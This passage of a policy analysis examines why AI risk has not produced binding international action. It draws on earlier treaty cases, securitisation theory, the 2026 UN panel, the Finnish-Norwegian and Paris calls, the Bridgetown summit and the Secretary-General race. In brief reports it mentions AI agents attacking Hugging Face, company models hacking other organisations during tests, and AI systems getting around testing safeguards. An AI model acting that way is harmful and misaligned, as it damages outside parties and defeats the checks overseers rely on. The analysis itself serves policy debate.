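| Autonomous weapons | Moderate | Expert talks that decide by consensus | Little, since they want the weapons | No negotiations after 12 years |

### What four cases can show

A central place on the agenda is neither sufficient for action, as atomic energy shows, nor necessary, as ozone shows. Technical talks don't reliably lead to action either, since they worked for ozone but have so far failed for autonomous weapons.

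Great-power interest fits the results best, but the fit is partly an illusion because historians infer what a government wanted partly from what it signed. In 1986 several European governments were still resisting deep cuts in CFCs, and an observer could reasonably have predicted failure. Four cases also can't cover the eight possible combinations of prominence, venue and great-power interest, even if each is rated only high or low.

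Past cases are also hard to compare because heads of government tend to take up the problems that their officials couldn't solve. Those problems are more likely to end in failure wherever they are handled. Climate negotiations might have gone worse in a technical forum, because they involve the whole energy system, while the ozone talks involved a few chemicals. Donors who put HIV/AIDS at the top of the agenda did follow up with money, although they had to pay for medicine rather than restrain their own industries or armies. The record therefore can't show how much a central place on the agenda would raise the chance of a deal on AI.

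### Threats to humanity and threats to the nation

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory of securitisation, in which a leader who declares that survival is at stake can break ordinary rules only if the audience accepts the claim. Breaking the rules might mean spending without the usual debate or restricting people's freedom.

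In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why a central place on the agenda so rarely leads to action when humanity itself is in danger. He argued that one account of the danger, in which humanity is at risk and states must cooperate, competes with another, in which the nation is at risk and must stay ahead of its rivals. Joint action requires the great powers to agree on the first account, because they control the dangerous technology and nobody can force them to give it up. They are less likely to agree when the balance of power is shifting, since each then fears that it will fall behind if it holds back.

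Putting atomic energy at the centre of the global agenda did not stop countries from developing and testing bombs. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced a choice between "the quick and the dead". Little more than two weeks later the American navy began atomic tests in the Pacific, while Soviet scientists were working on their own bomb.

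AI also fits this pattern so far. Shortly before the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, Donald Trump called the claim that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*. Trump is the most important audience for the warning, and he has rejected it, at least in public. He accepts the national account, in which the United States must stay ahead of China. That same month, the two governments agreed on a hotline but not on limits, as we would expect on Sears's theory.

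But a theory of why states fail can make failure look more certain than it is. Sears also gave weight to what leaders believe, and beliefs can change quickly. Ronald Reagan took office as a fierce critic of arms control. But in 1985 he and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

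### What alarm can do

Alarm can produce global rules quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate. But the Council didn't define terrorism, and some governments used their new laws against journalists and political opponents. A hurried resolution on "dangerous AI" could be abused in the same way, for instance by a government that wanted to ban software its critics use to avoid censorship.

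Alarm can also feed rivalry. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it still went on to build a thousand new long-range missiles. A president who hears that AI will determine who rules the world may conclude that his country should develop it faster.

Emergency powers are a particular worry with AI because extreme concentration of power is one of the dangers. A government that seized the leading laboratories in the name of safety would gain the systems that could make such concentration possible. Those who want an emergency response to loss of control over AI should say who would supervise the government during the emergency and when its powers would end.

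The events of 2026 show what alarm about AI has led to so far. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and days later Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

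Governments reacted within weeks. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that even Trump called in technology companies, which accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. Alarm has evidently led to meetings, declarations and voluntary promises, but no government has yet accepted an international obligation because of it.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

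The UN's permanent bodies on AI predate that alarm. They grew out of a report by an advisory group that Guterres had appointed (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In August 2025 the General Assembly created both the 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). That same morning the United States forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could have forced a vote on the AI resolution too, so it presumably thought the new bodies were harmless.

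The panel has worked quickly, presenting its preliminary report in July 2026 and a first shorter paper on a single theme in September. The Dialogue met for two days in Geneva in July, with speeches by ministers, thematic sessions and side events, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a debate on AI before, Berliner Zeitung reports.

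These are gains for countries that had no seat elsewhere. But the panel can only describe risks, and the Dialogue can only discuss them. Guterres said in Geneva that his biggest concern was AI in military hands (Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026)). The Dialogue doesn't cover military AI, and the talks on autonomous weapons have failed to settle the issue.

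### Two calls and a summit

Governments that wanted more than a dialogue launched three initiatives between September and November 2026. The figures for the Paris Call combine The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) with later counts by the UN and by Macron.

| Initiative | Who joined | Who was missing | What it obliges anyone to do | Money |
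|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, led by Finland and Norway (21 September) | 22 leaders at first; 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | The United States and China; also Britain and France at the launch | Nothing binding | None promised |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November) | 6 states and 10 companies at first; 17 or 18 states and 10 or 11 companies two weeks later | The United States, China, Google and Meta at the launch | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents; no deadlines or common risk limits | None reported |
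| Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety (23 November) | Barbados and the UN as hosts; more than 250 participants | No known commitment from the United States or China | Nothing; the hosts asked states to draw up a risk framework | About $3 billion sought for the proposed fund; no donors named |

The Finnish and Norwegian call is the most ambitious. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards. Its endorsers want states to explore setting up an institution, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But they haven't created an agency, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that they haven't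 said which abilities would trigger a meeting of states.

They also ask for "mandatory" testing before companies release a model. A declaration can't require this, but the governments endorsing it could do so at home, and Germany or Canada could start without waiting for the UN. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, also argues against waiting. He says a world agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already use existing laws against hacking and make developers liable. He would threaten company heads with prison, or their companies with fines in the billions. This would punish companies whose agents attack outsiders but do less about dangers that no law yet covers.

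At Bridgetown, Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). This was probably the most useful proposal of the autumn. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade to put pressure on outsiders, and the European Union could adopt such a rule without American consent. But the rule would cover only models sold in Europe, so a laboratory could keep its most dangerous model for its own use without ever submitting it to a European test.

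Accounts of what Guterres asked for at Bridgetown differ. dpa-AFX quotes him asking states to "begin discussions" on a risk framework, while The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) and Mediafax, both using AFP's reports, say he wanted states to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Beginning discussions is a much easier target to meet than developing a framework. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems, according to Global Issues.

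Poorer countries need that help. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the host, wanted AI companies to pay if one of their agents hacks a bank in Barbados, and the right to switch off any system her government buys. A small state could write both terms into its purchase contracts, at least if it bought together with its neighbours. Neither the help nor the contracts would stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training a system it couldn't control.

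The absence of the United States and China is a change from 2023, when both were among the 28 governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. The United States refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit of 2025, then signed the one in New Delhi in February 2026. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the New Delhi statement required little of companies.

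A weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one. The 1985 ozone convention set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The risk framework would be a similar first step if, by November 2027, it defined a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one, and named the people who would check compliance. If it only listed principles, it would be closer to the Delhi declaration.

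### What a central place would require

The most obvious way to give AI risks a central place on the agenda is a special session of the General Assembly. Calling one requires the support of 97 member states, so the 32 behind the Finnish and Norwegian call would need 65 more. Past sessions have had mixed results. The 1978 special session on disarmament agreed on a long programme and set up much of the machinery that diplomats still use, but the next two, in 1982 and 1988, ended without agreement on substance. A session gives governments a date and an audience, but they have to prepare the agreement beforehand.

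A standing item on AI at the Security Council would mean regular briefings regardless of which country held the presidency. Adding an item is a procedural matter, so it takes nine of the 15 votes and nobody can veto it. But any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) could veto binding measures. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a promising model. It obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of terrorists' hands and has a committee to follow up. A similar resolution on AI and engineered pathogens might pass, since no permanent member wants terrorists to obtain such pathogens and Trump proposed in 2025 to use AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. A resolution to slow the leading laboratories would almost certainly be vetoed.

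A negotiating mandate would commit states to writing an agreement, and its most important provision would be how they make decisions. If they need consensus, a single government can stall the talks, as in Geneva. If a majority is enough, they can finish quickly but without the countries that matter. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after a few weeks of negotiation, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Negotiators could also provide that a treaty takes effect only when the main AI powers have ratified it. The comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996 has a similar condition, requiring ratification by 44 named states, and is still not in force.

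The G20 can't write treaties, but the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union all belong to it, and its officials meet throughout the year. Britain says it will put AI "at the heart" of its presidency in 2027. Ed Miliband's speech to the Security Council, published by the FCDO, gives the fullest outline of its plans so far. He wanted rigorous tests of frontier models, more access for governments to what companies are doing, and stronger defences for when tests fail. The list of subjects for the G20 year is much wider, from jobs and the protection of children to biosecurity and financial stability. If Britain tries to cover all of them, it may get only a brief statement on each.

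Britain has a good precedent from its own time as host. At the London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, a small body in Basel that agrees standards for national regulators to apply. An equivalent for AI could define incidents and tests without governing anyone directly, which might make it acceptable to the US government. But in 2009 banks had just collapsed across the rich world, and every leader at the summit needed a deal. Britain would also need the next host, South Korea, to continue the work. South Korea has already chaired a Security Council debate on AI, so the subject has a better chance than usual of staying on the agenda for more than a year.

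### Who will follow Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, five weeks after asking for the framework, and says he will urge his successor to pay special attention to control of AI. The Secretary-General can call meetings, put forward texts and bring threats to the Security Council, but can't make states agree. Ban's part in the Paris Agreement shows what a Secretary-General can do when the great powers are willing, as Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had shown they were by announcing climate targets together in 2014.

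The Security Council can't agree on a successor to Guterres. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto, and the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, produced no winner. The votes below come from Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports five votes against Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, where Infokava reports seven. The views on AI are mostly from a July debate reported in Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. Ivonne A-Baki's come from Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), and Olara Otunnu's from TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*.

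| Candidate | For | Against (permanent members) | Stated view on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 (2) | Spread AI faster, so that digital divides don't widen |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 (1) | Not a campaign theme |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 7 (2) | Young people are worried about jobs and creativity |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 (3) | No "IAEA for AI"; a shared platform to agree rules of behaviour |
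| María Fernanda Espinosa, Ecuador | Far behind | At least one permanent member | Use AI for good, with human dignity as its "source code" |
| Olara Otunnu, Uganda | Far behind | At least one permanent member | A special UN body to oversee its work on AI, including safety |
| Ivonne A-Baki, Ecuador | Last | At least one permanent member | Regulate AI like nuclear weapons; the United States and China must agree |

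An eighth candidate, Feridun Sinirlioğlu of Türkiye, also trails far behind. Gulf News' *Lana Nusseibeh, the UAE’s nominee for UN Secretary General* (2026) describes Nusseibeh's platform as focused on preventing conflicts and getting value for money, though the Emirati government endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

Grossi's doubts deserve attention because he runs the IAEA, the agency Støre took as a model. He says AI development is too diffuse for that kind of oversight. His argument is strong for models that anyone can download, but weaker for the most advanced systems, which a few companies train in enormous data centres that inspectors could find.

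The two candidates who want the strongest UN role on AI are near the bottom of the poll, but the Council's members have other reasons for their votes. Some Republican lawmakers want Washington to veto Grynspan over abortion, and Nusseibeh faces criticism over her country's alleged support for a militia in Sudan, which it denies. Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, by Jérôme Crettol, who sells AI tools to diplomats, argues that the winner's harder task will be to use AI inside a shrinking organisation, and notes that Grynspan's agency did so after losing a fifth of its posts.

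The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has begun to talk of "caretaker or interim options" in case the Council can't choose a Secretary-General in time, according to Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026). The Council has decided late before, recommending Kurt Waldheim only on 21 December 1971. A caretaker would have little authority to press the United States and China for a framework by next November. None of the four leading candidates has made loss of control a main theme, so even a new Secretary-General might not press very hard. Britain and the governments behind the two calls will therefore probably have to do most of the pressing.
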